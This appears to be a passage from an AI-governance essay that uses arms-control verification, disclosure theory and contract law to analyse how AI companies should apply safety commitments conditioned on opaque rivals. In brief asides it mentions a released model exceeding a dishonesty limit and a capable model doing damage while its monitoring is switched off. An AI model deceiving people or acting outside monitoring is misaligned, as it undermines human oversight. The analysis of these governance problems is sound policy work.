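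Another option is to require at least four of the five companies to be committed. If each is 90 per cent likely to be committed, the chance of this is 92 per cent. But A's loss from holding back would then depend on how capable the fifth company's models were. This is another reason to prefer a rule based on the most capable models to a count of companies.

Multiplying probabilities can also work in the verifier's favour. *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, pointed out that the Soviet Union would have to hide a new weapon during development, testing, production and deployment. Even if American intelligence had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the weapon at each stage, it would miss all four only 6 per cent of the time. An AI company that trained a forbidden model might similarly have to hide it during training, internal use and release. But the chances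 of detection at each stage would be less independent if the company could restrict who sees the records for all three, and detecting the model at release would be too late to prevent any harm it did inside the company.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials argued about the same problem for much of the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an unattainable certainty. They asked instead whether verification was adequate, and rated their confidence that it was as High, High Moderate, Moderate, Low or Very Low. A rival would learn more from even a rough rating like this than from the phrase "strong evidence".

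During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States considered a treaty adequately verifiable if it was highly confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, argued that this put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to stay hidden wouldn't be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to affect the military balance would be detected in time.

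Critics thought the standard was too lenient. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejected the assumption that small violations were irrelevant and argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification, which meant that the United States should also be able to detect lesser violations that might call for a political response.

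In practice the two standards were similar, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) notes. Defenders of both promised to detect a significant breach in time to respond. The report quotes the arms control negotiator Paul Nitze's 1988 testimony for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. Nitze claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would have some indication if the Soviet Union deployed a militarily meaningful force for any length of time.

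The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed four considerations, reproduced by SIPRI, that fit the decision rule well: how friendly or hostile the states were, how much danger a violation would pose, how easily the other side could respond, and how much the treaty was worth politically. How friendly or hostile the states are corresponds to A's starting estimate of *p*. The danger and the difficulty of responding together determine L₁, and the treaty's political value determines L₂.

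A needs less confidence at the outset if it can respond quickly. Suppose A loses one point for every month a false match goes unnoticed and three points for a missed match. If A would take nine months to discover its mistake, L₁ is 9 and it needs 75 per cent confidence. If it would take one month, L₁ is 1 and it needs 25 per cent. A developer that is unsure of a rival can therefore begin a delay on modest evidence if it will get frequent updates and can end the delay when they turn bad.

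Verification can also deter a rival from cheating. SIPRI points out that a country watching for secret nuclear tests may want a 90 per cent chance of detecting one, though a 30 per cent chance might be enough to deter the tester. At 30 per cent, a rival would expect to lose by cheating if the harm from getting caught were more than about two and a third times the gain from going undetected. Regular audits that miss most breaches could therefore still make A more confident in B, provided that exposure would hurt B badly enough.

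### Which breaches are significant

For a competitor clause, a breach by B is significant if A would not have held back had it known about the breach. A would have no reason to change its plans if B's safety team approved a model a day late, but it would have one if B trained a model past the agreed threshold without the safeguards it promised.

Small breaches still count as evidence, as SALT's critics rightly argued. Suppose A is 82 per cent sure that B's commitment is sincere after a clean audit, then learns of a minor lapse of a kind three times as common among companies with hollow commitments as among those with sincere ones. A's confidence should fall to 60 per cent, below a threshold of 75 per cent. When xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, the release may have done little harm, but a rival could reasonably have trusted xAI's other promises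 less afterwards.

Their case was weaker if they wanted every small breach to count as a violation of the whole agreement. SIPRI warns that strictly enforcing minor provisions requires closer monitoring, which inevitably produces more false alarms. If an auditor checks 100 of B's controls and has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly recording a failure on each, B would appear to fail at least one about 87 per cent of the time, even if its record were perfect.

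A breach that looks small as a percentage can also be hard to defend in public. SIPRI discusses a proposal for a ban on producing nuclear explosives that would have treated verification as adequate if it could detect secret production of more than 10 per cent of the existing American stockpile over ten years. Even 1 per cent of that stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Similarly, if B ran a hundred million internal AI sessions a year and an auditor reported that it monitored 99 per cent of them, a million would have gone unwatched.

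### Whether a finding comes in time

Arms controllers compared a delay in detection with the time a violator would need to complete a violation. In April 1979, after the United States had lost two listening posts in Iran, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would take about a year to regain the ability to verify a new treaty adequately. The New York Times reported that he didn't consider the gap decisive, partly because the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to complete a violation. According to the Mershon Center, a major weapon took ten years or more to go from the start of research to deployment.

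AI developers have much less time. Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports can be two months out of date, which is longer than the company's six-week delay. A rival that relied on such a review to decide whether to join a delay of that length could get the evidence it needed after the delay had ended. For short delays, A would need direct contact with an assessor already working inside B.

Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. On-site inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, and the United States became aware of a problem with Russia's compliance only after 2010 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). American officials raised their concerns in meetings from 2013, but Russia repeatedly denied any violation while deploying several battalions of the disputed missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range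 Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

An AI developer can respond more easily, by resuming the work it postponed. It won't get back the time it lost, but it doesn't need a new weapon to restore its position. It can also act on less evidence when the action is mild. The Mershon paper proposed that the United States should be able to question the Soviet Union on suspicion alone, and it treated the answer as further evidence. A could likewise question B at the first doubt, ask for an extra inspection if the answer was poor, and end its delay only after a well-supported finding.

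### Missiles can be counted

The comparison with arms control is weakest when it comes to what inspectors examine. Ifft, in a working paper on nuclear verification, reports that the United States and Russia have high confidence in their counts of deployed missiles, launchers, warheads and heavy bombers. An inspector who finds eleven missiles where a treaty allows ten has found a violation. Nobody can count AI safeguards this way. A classifier that blocks every attack an auditor tries may fail against a new jailbreak the next day, and the company can change the classifier within hours of the audit.

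Even countable objects have led to disputes over definitions. The INF Treaty prohibited the Soviet Union from possessing SS-23 missiles after 1988. In 1990 the United States discovered some in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, none of which had joined the treaty. The missiles were plainly there, but whether they violated the treaty depended on who "possessed" them, as Paula DeSutter, a former head of the State Department's verification bureau, explains in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Terms such as "strong argument" and "comparable safeguards" leave far more room for such disputes.

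Brown's double bind may not hold for AI either. It worked because both superpowers already had so many weapons that only a large, and therefore visible, effort could upset the balance. In an AI company, a small breach can be hidden and still be serious. Satellites can't detect an engineer switching off a model's monitoring for a weekend, but a capable model could do lasting damage in that time. The double bind applies better to promises to delay training, because a large training run takes months and involves many people.

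One answer is to promise only what others can check. Smith (2020), who worked on verification under Reagan, says in *Verification After the New START Treaty* that negotiators designed the INF Treaty and START for effective verification from the outset. AI developers could likewise promise, for instance, to log every internal use of a model above the threshold and let an assessor search the logs, instead of promising "appropriate" monitoring.

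SIPRI objects that countries would have had to give up on banning chemical weapons or all nuclear tests if they had insisted on agreements they could verify without ambiguity. But the record of going ahead anyway is discouraging. The US Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 even though it was hard to verify, and the Soviet Union was soon violating it on a massive scale. DeSutter advises that if effective verification isn't attainable, "it is best to say so", and that the United States can still pursue the agreement if it judges this to be in its interest. A developer could do the same by announcing that it is only 40 per cent sure of a rival's commitment and will wait anyway, because a short delay does it little harm.

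## What should follow when a rival is opaque

Anthropic may already need to apply its competitor clauses. On 10 November 2026, it wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and on Anthropic's overall rate of progress. Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has met the threshold, though it calls that assessment uncertain. But its promise to delay while it leads also covers a highly capable model it "will imminently develop", so the promise could already apply if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

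How much evidence a developer has about its rivals' safety commitments depends on how much they reveal. A rival is opaque when outsiders lack the evidence to judge its commitments, whether or not that is deliberate. A developer facing an opaque rival has to decide whether the rival's silence is itself evidence and, if it isn't, what the developer's own promise requires.

### Why silence can be bad news

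In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) separately showed why a buyer should distrust a seller who says nothing. Their argument also applies to a rival developer that says nothing about its safeguards.

Suppose each company's safeguards have a rating between 0 and 100, with every rating equally likely. A company can prove its rating for free or stay silent, but it can't lie. If all of them stay silent, a rival will assume the average, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by proving its rating. Once those companies have done so, the silent ones average 25, so every company above 25 gains by proving its rating too. This continues until every company rated above 0 has a reason to prove its rating, and the rival can assume that any company still silent is rated 0.

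The argument works only if the silent company wants others to think well of its safeguards, which it does under most competitor clauses. If company A believes that silent company B has strong safeguards, A may have to match them or may lose its right to relax its own, and B gains either way.

Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads reverses this. A rival gains if Anthropic believes the rival is far behind, because Anthropic then has to wait. A rival that is far behind would want to prove it, so silence suggests that the rival is close. The inference is weaker for a company that is raising money, since it also wants investors to think it is ahead.

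People don't always draw these inferences. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, found that participants assumed withheld information was more favorable than it was. Participants with poor results often stayed silent and benefited from that assumption. A company's reviewers could make the same mistake about a rival.

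### Where the argument fails

Companies usually lose something by disclosing. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) works out how this affects which companies disclose, and the same ratings can illustrate the result. Suppose a company that proves its rating loses the equivalent of 20 points. A company rated 40 ends up with 20 if it discloses. If all the companies below 40 are silent, they average 20, so it also gets 20 by staying silent. So only companies rated above 40 disclose. In general, every company rated below twice the loss stays silent. Once the loss reaches 50 points, no company discloses and silence carries no information.

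A recent case at Anthropic shows how strongly disclosure can conflict with confidentiality. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

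In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions: the material was commercially sensitive, and publishing it risked showing others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but they justify the same redactions, so a rival can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety rather than profit.

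A company may also be unable to prove its case. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers companies that may have nothing to disclose. Suppose a quarter of companies have no credible way to prove their ratings, whether good or bad. Companies that could prove a low rating can now hide among them. The balance point is a rating of 33:

- The quarter that can't prove anything has an average rating of 50.
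- Of the other three quarters, the third with ratings below 33 stay silent. They make up another quarter of all companies, and their average is about 17.
- The silent half therefore averages 33, so a company rated just above that gains by speaking and one rated just below does not.

A silent company in this example is still worse than average, but far from the worst possible. AI safety is close to this case because there is no agreed method for showing that safeguards are adequate. Companies can even be slow to learn facts about themselves. Zinner reports that Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.

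### Four kinds of opacity

A developer's failure to publish safety information is stronger evidence of carelessness where a careful developer would be expected to publish. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. When so few publish, silence does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

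A developer's failure to publish a safety framework is stronger evidence of carelessness when publication is required. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of careful developers and 15 per cent of careless ones publish voluntarily. A rival that initially thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless should still be 45 per cent confident that it is careful if it publishes nothing. Now suppose that a law like California's requires publication, and that 2 per cent of careful developers and 40 per cent of careless ones fail to comply. The rival's confidence in a developer that publishes nothing should then fall to 5 per cent. For the same reason, a missing framework is stronger evidence against a company that promised one at Seoul than against one that never did.

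A silent developer may also have shown its evidence to someone else. China requires many providers of generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. But Zhang and colleagues note that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, so a rival would learn little about catastrophic risk from a pass, even if it could see the result.

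A reader of a redacted document at least knows that something is missing. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in its public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason, such as a legal duty, trade secrets, public safety or privacy.

Anthropic's August 2026 report suggests that readers should be wary of what a public statement leaves out. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators showed its progress accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". Its threshold is a factor of 2, and Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public statement was true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR agreed in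 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. If METR had lacked that right, a rival might have mistaken missing evidence for an absence of bad news. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under worse terms, since Anthropic could veto or redact the whole review. They state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. That is reassuring about their review, but a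 company with a veto can also hide the existence of an unfavourable one. A rival should therefore ask how many reviews were started, as well as read those that were published.

**Secrecy required by a state.** A government may forbid a developer to describe its work for the armed forces or how it protects a model. If the ban applies to careful and careless developers alike, a developer's silence is not evidence of carelessness. Intelligence agencies apply the same reasoning when they refuse to confirm or deny even harmless facts, so that a refusal reveals nothing. State secrecy may still be evidence of capability, because governments are more likely to classify work they think has military value.

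An outsider first has to know whether a government is responsible for a developer's silence. Some internet companies have regularly published statements that they have received no secret government orders, so that readers can infer that they may have received one if the statements stop. An AI developer could similarly state each quarter that no government restricts what it publishes about its safeguards. It is uncertain whether this would be legal, because a government might object that dropping the statement reveals a secret.

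When a developer can't speak about its safety commitments, its government may be able to. Amodei welcomes the incident hotline that the United States and China have agreed to set up, and wants the two countries to coordinate further on AI safety. The hotline gives the governments a starting point for that coordination, but it won't establish what a laboratory has promised.

**A developer that may not exist.** A change from publishing to silence can be evidence of a hidden laboratory, though constant silence can't, because it would look the same if there were no laboratory. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they were probably working on a bomb. If a group of AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that would be similar evidence, together with large unexplained purchases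 of chips and electricity.

Fear of a hidden rival can also be mistaken. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would have one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned from captured papers that Germany was nowhere near a weapon, but the American project continued. A competitor clause that took account of every developer that might exist would never settle anything, because a company such as Anthropic could not have clear evidence that no hidden competitor would soon catch up. The clause is best read as covering only developers for which there is some positive evidence.

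### Five rules for an opaque rival

Suppose company A has promised to hold back the training and release of its next model as long as company B is under a matching commitment. B is a known developer close to the same capability, and it has published nothing useful. A could follow any of five rules.

| Rule | What A does | What has to be true for the rule to make sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Opacity leaves the promise unbinding** | Carries on | A promised only to respond to evidence, and needn't look for it |
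| **Opacity counts as a match** | Holds back for as long as B is silent | Silent rivals are usually committed, or holding back alone does little harm |
| **The promise binds in part** | Delays the release but continues training | The easier part of the promise achieves much of its purpose |
| **The promise binds for a fixed period, unless someone shows a breach** | Holds back fully for, say, six weeks | A can afford the wait, and evidence may arrive during it |
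| **A must first ask** | Puts the question to B, and decides after the deadline | B can answer safely, and a refusal would mean something |

Treating the promise as not binding follows its wording, and is roughly how Anthropic's matching clause works now. But A then benefits from its own ignorance. If every developer used this rule, a group of careful companies that disclose little would all race, each waiting for evidence that none had asked for.

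Treating a silent rival as if it had matched the commitment avoids that outcome but removes B's reason to disclose. A is already restraining itself, so B gains nothing by proving its safeguards and might reveal a weakness. This reverses the disclosure argument, because the companies with the most to hide now benefit most from silence.

Partial compliance often makes little sense, even when the evidence is partial. Suppose A loses 3 points by holding back if B isn't committed, and 1 point by carrying on if B is. At even odds, the expected loss is 1.5 from holding back and 0.5 from carrying on. A half-measure that halves both losses has an expected loss of 1, which is worse than carrying on. A half-measure is worth taking only when the first steps lose unusually little or help unusually much. For example, if delaying only the release would lose A 0.5 points when B wasn't committed, and leave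 only 0.2 points of harm when B was, the expected loss would be 0.35, lower than for any of the other options. Some safeguards also don't work if they are only partly applied. Protecting half the copies of a model's weights does nothing against a thief who can take the other half.

A fixed period limits A's risk. But B can wait for the period to end, and breaches are hardest to catch at an opaque company, so the exception will rarely apply. If A keeps renewing the period, it ends up treating silence as a match. The rule is most useful when A expects particular evidence by a particular date. For example, a six-week pause starting in late November 2026 would run past 1 January 2027, when New York's law starts to require large developers to publish their frameworks.

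Asking first has two weaknesses. B has no obligation to reply, and A could ask for proof that it knows B can't give, then cite the refusal. Contract law has had to deal with both problems.

### Adequate assurance

A business that doubts its supplier will deliver may lose its money if it keeps paying, but if it stops and the supplier was ready to deliver, it has broken the contract itself. Section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a party with "reasonable grounds for insecurity" make a written demand for adequate assurance and, if commercially reasonable, suspend its own performance while it waits. If the other side doesn't provide the assurance within a reasonable time, up to thirty days, the law treats it as having repudiated the contract. Section 251 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts extends the idea to contracts in general, without the thirty-day limit.

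According to the official comments to section 2-609, a buyer of precision parts may have reason to worry if they learn that the seller has delivered defective parts to *other* customers. They add that a reputable seller can often satisfy the buyer by promising to fix a problem, while "a known corner-cutter" may have to post a guarantee. By the same reasoning, a rival would be justified in asking xAI for more than a signed statement because xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, even though xAI had never promised the rival anything.

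The analogy fails on one important point, which is that a contract lets the worried party suspend what it owes. Under a competitor clause, A owes restraint, so suspending it would mean pressing on with the model before B had replied. A month's delay is usually recoverable, but a dangerous release may not be, so A should keep holding back until the deadline passes.

B also has no contract to repudiate. If it fails to reply, the only consequence is that A may count the silence against it. A fair demand to a rival developer would contain the following:

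- **The reason.** A quotes its own clause and explains what it will do if B is committed and if B isn't.
- **One precise question.** For example, "If a model of yours crosses this threshold, will you delay it until these safeguards are in place, and until what date is that promise fixed?"
- **Several ways to answer.** B may point to a published text, send a statement signed by a senior executive, or have an assessor whom both companies accept report a bare yes or no.
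- **A deadline.** Thirty days would follow the commercial rule.
- **A's own answer** to the same question, with the same kind of proof.
- **Publicity.** A will publish the demand and whether B replied, though not B's confidential evidence.

A should not ask about launch dates or computing plans, which would raise problems under competition law and which it doesn't need to know.

Offering an assessor also makes a refusal more informative, because a company then has less to lose by proving its claim. In the ratings example, if proof loses a company 30 points, every company below 60 stays silent, and the silent ones average 30. If an assessor cuts that loss to 5 points, only companies below 10 stay silent, and they average 5. A company that refuses even this private and less damaging way of answering gives its rival much better reason for suspicion than one that never published.

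Anthropic would have to pass the same test if a rival asked, and sending its policy would not be enough. Mowshowitz reads version 3 of the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and much of it depends on whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic would need to state how long it would keep the relevant promise unchanged.

If a state forbids B to answer, B's refusal is little evidence of whether it has made a matching commitment. A can then ask its own government to raise the question with B's government, and rely on a fixed period in the meantime.

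### Who should bear the burden of proof

Even after asking and waiting, A may not know whether its rival has made matching commitments. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. One view is that it should fall on whoever wants weaker safeguards, because the public bears the risk of a mistake without having agreed to it. This also gives a company that would benefit from the uncertainty a reason to resolve it. American drug law takes this approach. Since 1962, a manufacturer has had to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe, and it can't sell the drug if its trials are inconclusive.

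Under a relaxation clause, A wants to lower its safeguards, so it has to show that B lacks comparable ones. B's silence doesn't show this, so opacity never triggers the clause. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation already works this way. Under a matching clause, A wants to stay at its lower level, so it has to show that B is not committed to a higher one. B's silence doesn't show this either, so A can't use it as a reason to ignore the clause. Anthropic's demand for strong evidence reverses this burden by requiring proof that B is committed.

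One objection is that B has the evidence, and courts sometimes put the burden of proof on the party with better access to the facts. A can't inspect B's internal systems, so it shouldn't have to be certain, but it should still ask B for evidence.

A more serious worry is that one secretive developer could hold back every careful one. Suppose A, C and D are open about their commitments and X publishes nothing. If none of the three can prove that X is uncommitted, all three have to wait while X carries on, which gives X a reason to stay secret. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and a rule that let such a state stop its competitors by publishing nothing would be hard to defend.

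Under Anthropic's current wording, X's silence can instead release Anthropic from any duty to match C and D, because the matching clause requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors. The careful companies may then race each other because one company is opaque to all of them. X therefore has a reason to speak if it would prefer everyone to hold back, but not if it wants to race.

The worry about X is also limited to duties that slow a developer down. A can keep its classifiers running and monitor its internal models without letting X overtake it. A developer with a lead can also give up some of it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-week delay uses up between 12 and 23 per cent of such a lead. If A, C and D were nine months ahead of X and wanted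 to keep a margin of six, they could wait up to three months for one another without knowing anything about X's commitments.

Amodei also says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. An opaque American rival could therefore be more of a problem for a careful developer than an opaque Chinese one, though the American rival is easier to question and has to comply with California's law.

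In the best version of the burden-of-proof view, the burden starts with A and can shift to X. A must first ask X about its commitments, offer reasonable ways to answer, wait until the deadline and examine any outside evidence. If X still refuses to answer without a legal reason, A may treat it as uncommitted and stop waiting for it. A would then have applied its matching clause honestly, and X's secrecy would have delayed A by about a month.

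Before invoking a relaxation clause, A should need evidence, beyond X's refusal, that X has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A can often get this evidence by testing X's public product. If X has no public product, people who want to misuse a model probably can't access X's model, so A would add real danger by weakening its own protections.

### When opacity calls for more protection

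One part of Anthropic's policy already supports stronger safeguards when a rival is opaque. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest attackers that are not part of a credible safety regime. A developer that can't show it belongs to such a regime therefore still counts as a potential thief, whatever the reason for its silence.

Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4, the fourth of five security levels that the research organisation RAND describes. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Anthropic makes a similar recommendation for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons.

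Suspicion is reasonable here because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If A protects its weights against a developer that would never have stolen them, it wastes money and slows its own staff. If A fails to protect them and the developer steals them, A can't get them back. The precaution also weakens the case for racing a secretive rival, since a careful company loses its lead anyway if its weights are stolen. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not committed to following it alone.

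Better security can make a developer more opaque. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which it could not have safely published before fixing them. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring that all its regular staff receive unredacted risk reports, and now promises them to at least 200 employees. Each step is defensible, but each leaves fewer people able to confirm what the company is doing. If rivals respond to one another's secrecy by becoming more secretive, all of them will find it harder to show that they are careful. The remedy is to give an outside assessor access to the secure systems from the start, as part of the security plan.

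### Refusing to look

A developer can also create the opacity it later complains about. Suppose B offers to let an assessor confirm its commitment, but A's lawyers advise against replying because confirmation would force A to delay a launch. If A follows that advice, it can truthfully say that it has no strong evidence about B.

The law calls this wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) as believing there is a high probability that a fact exists and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The law treats a party that does this much as if it had known the fact. In that case, a Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer. It then hired a lawyer to check whether the product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. The lawyer found no problem, and the Court held that his opinion did not excuse the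 company.

A company could do the same with an AI assessor. It might commission a study of B's public model, leave B's commitments out of the terms of reference, and then report that independent experts had found no evidence of a match.

The Court's test is too narrow for competitor clauses because it excuses a company that is merely careless about finding out. That makes sense when the penalty is for breaking the law. But a developer that has told the public its restraint depends on its rivals has taken on the job of finding out about them, as good faith would require. It should have to investigate even if it doesn't already suspect what it will find.

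An English case of 1722, *Armory v Delamirie*, suggests a remedy. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. Since the goldsmith didn't produce the jewel, the judge told the jury to assume it was of the finest quality. If A refuses to look at B's evidence, everyone else should likewise assume that the evidence would have shown a matching commitment, and A should have to hold back until it does look.

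To apply this remedy, outsiders need to know that B made the offer. B can publish the date of the offer without publishing the evidence. A can record every offer and request it receives from a rival, and let its assessor read the record. The assessor could then find out if A's executives had told their staff not to open a message from B.
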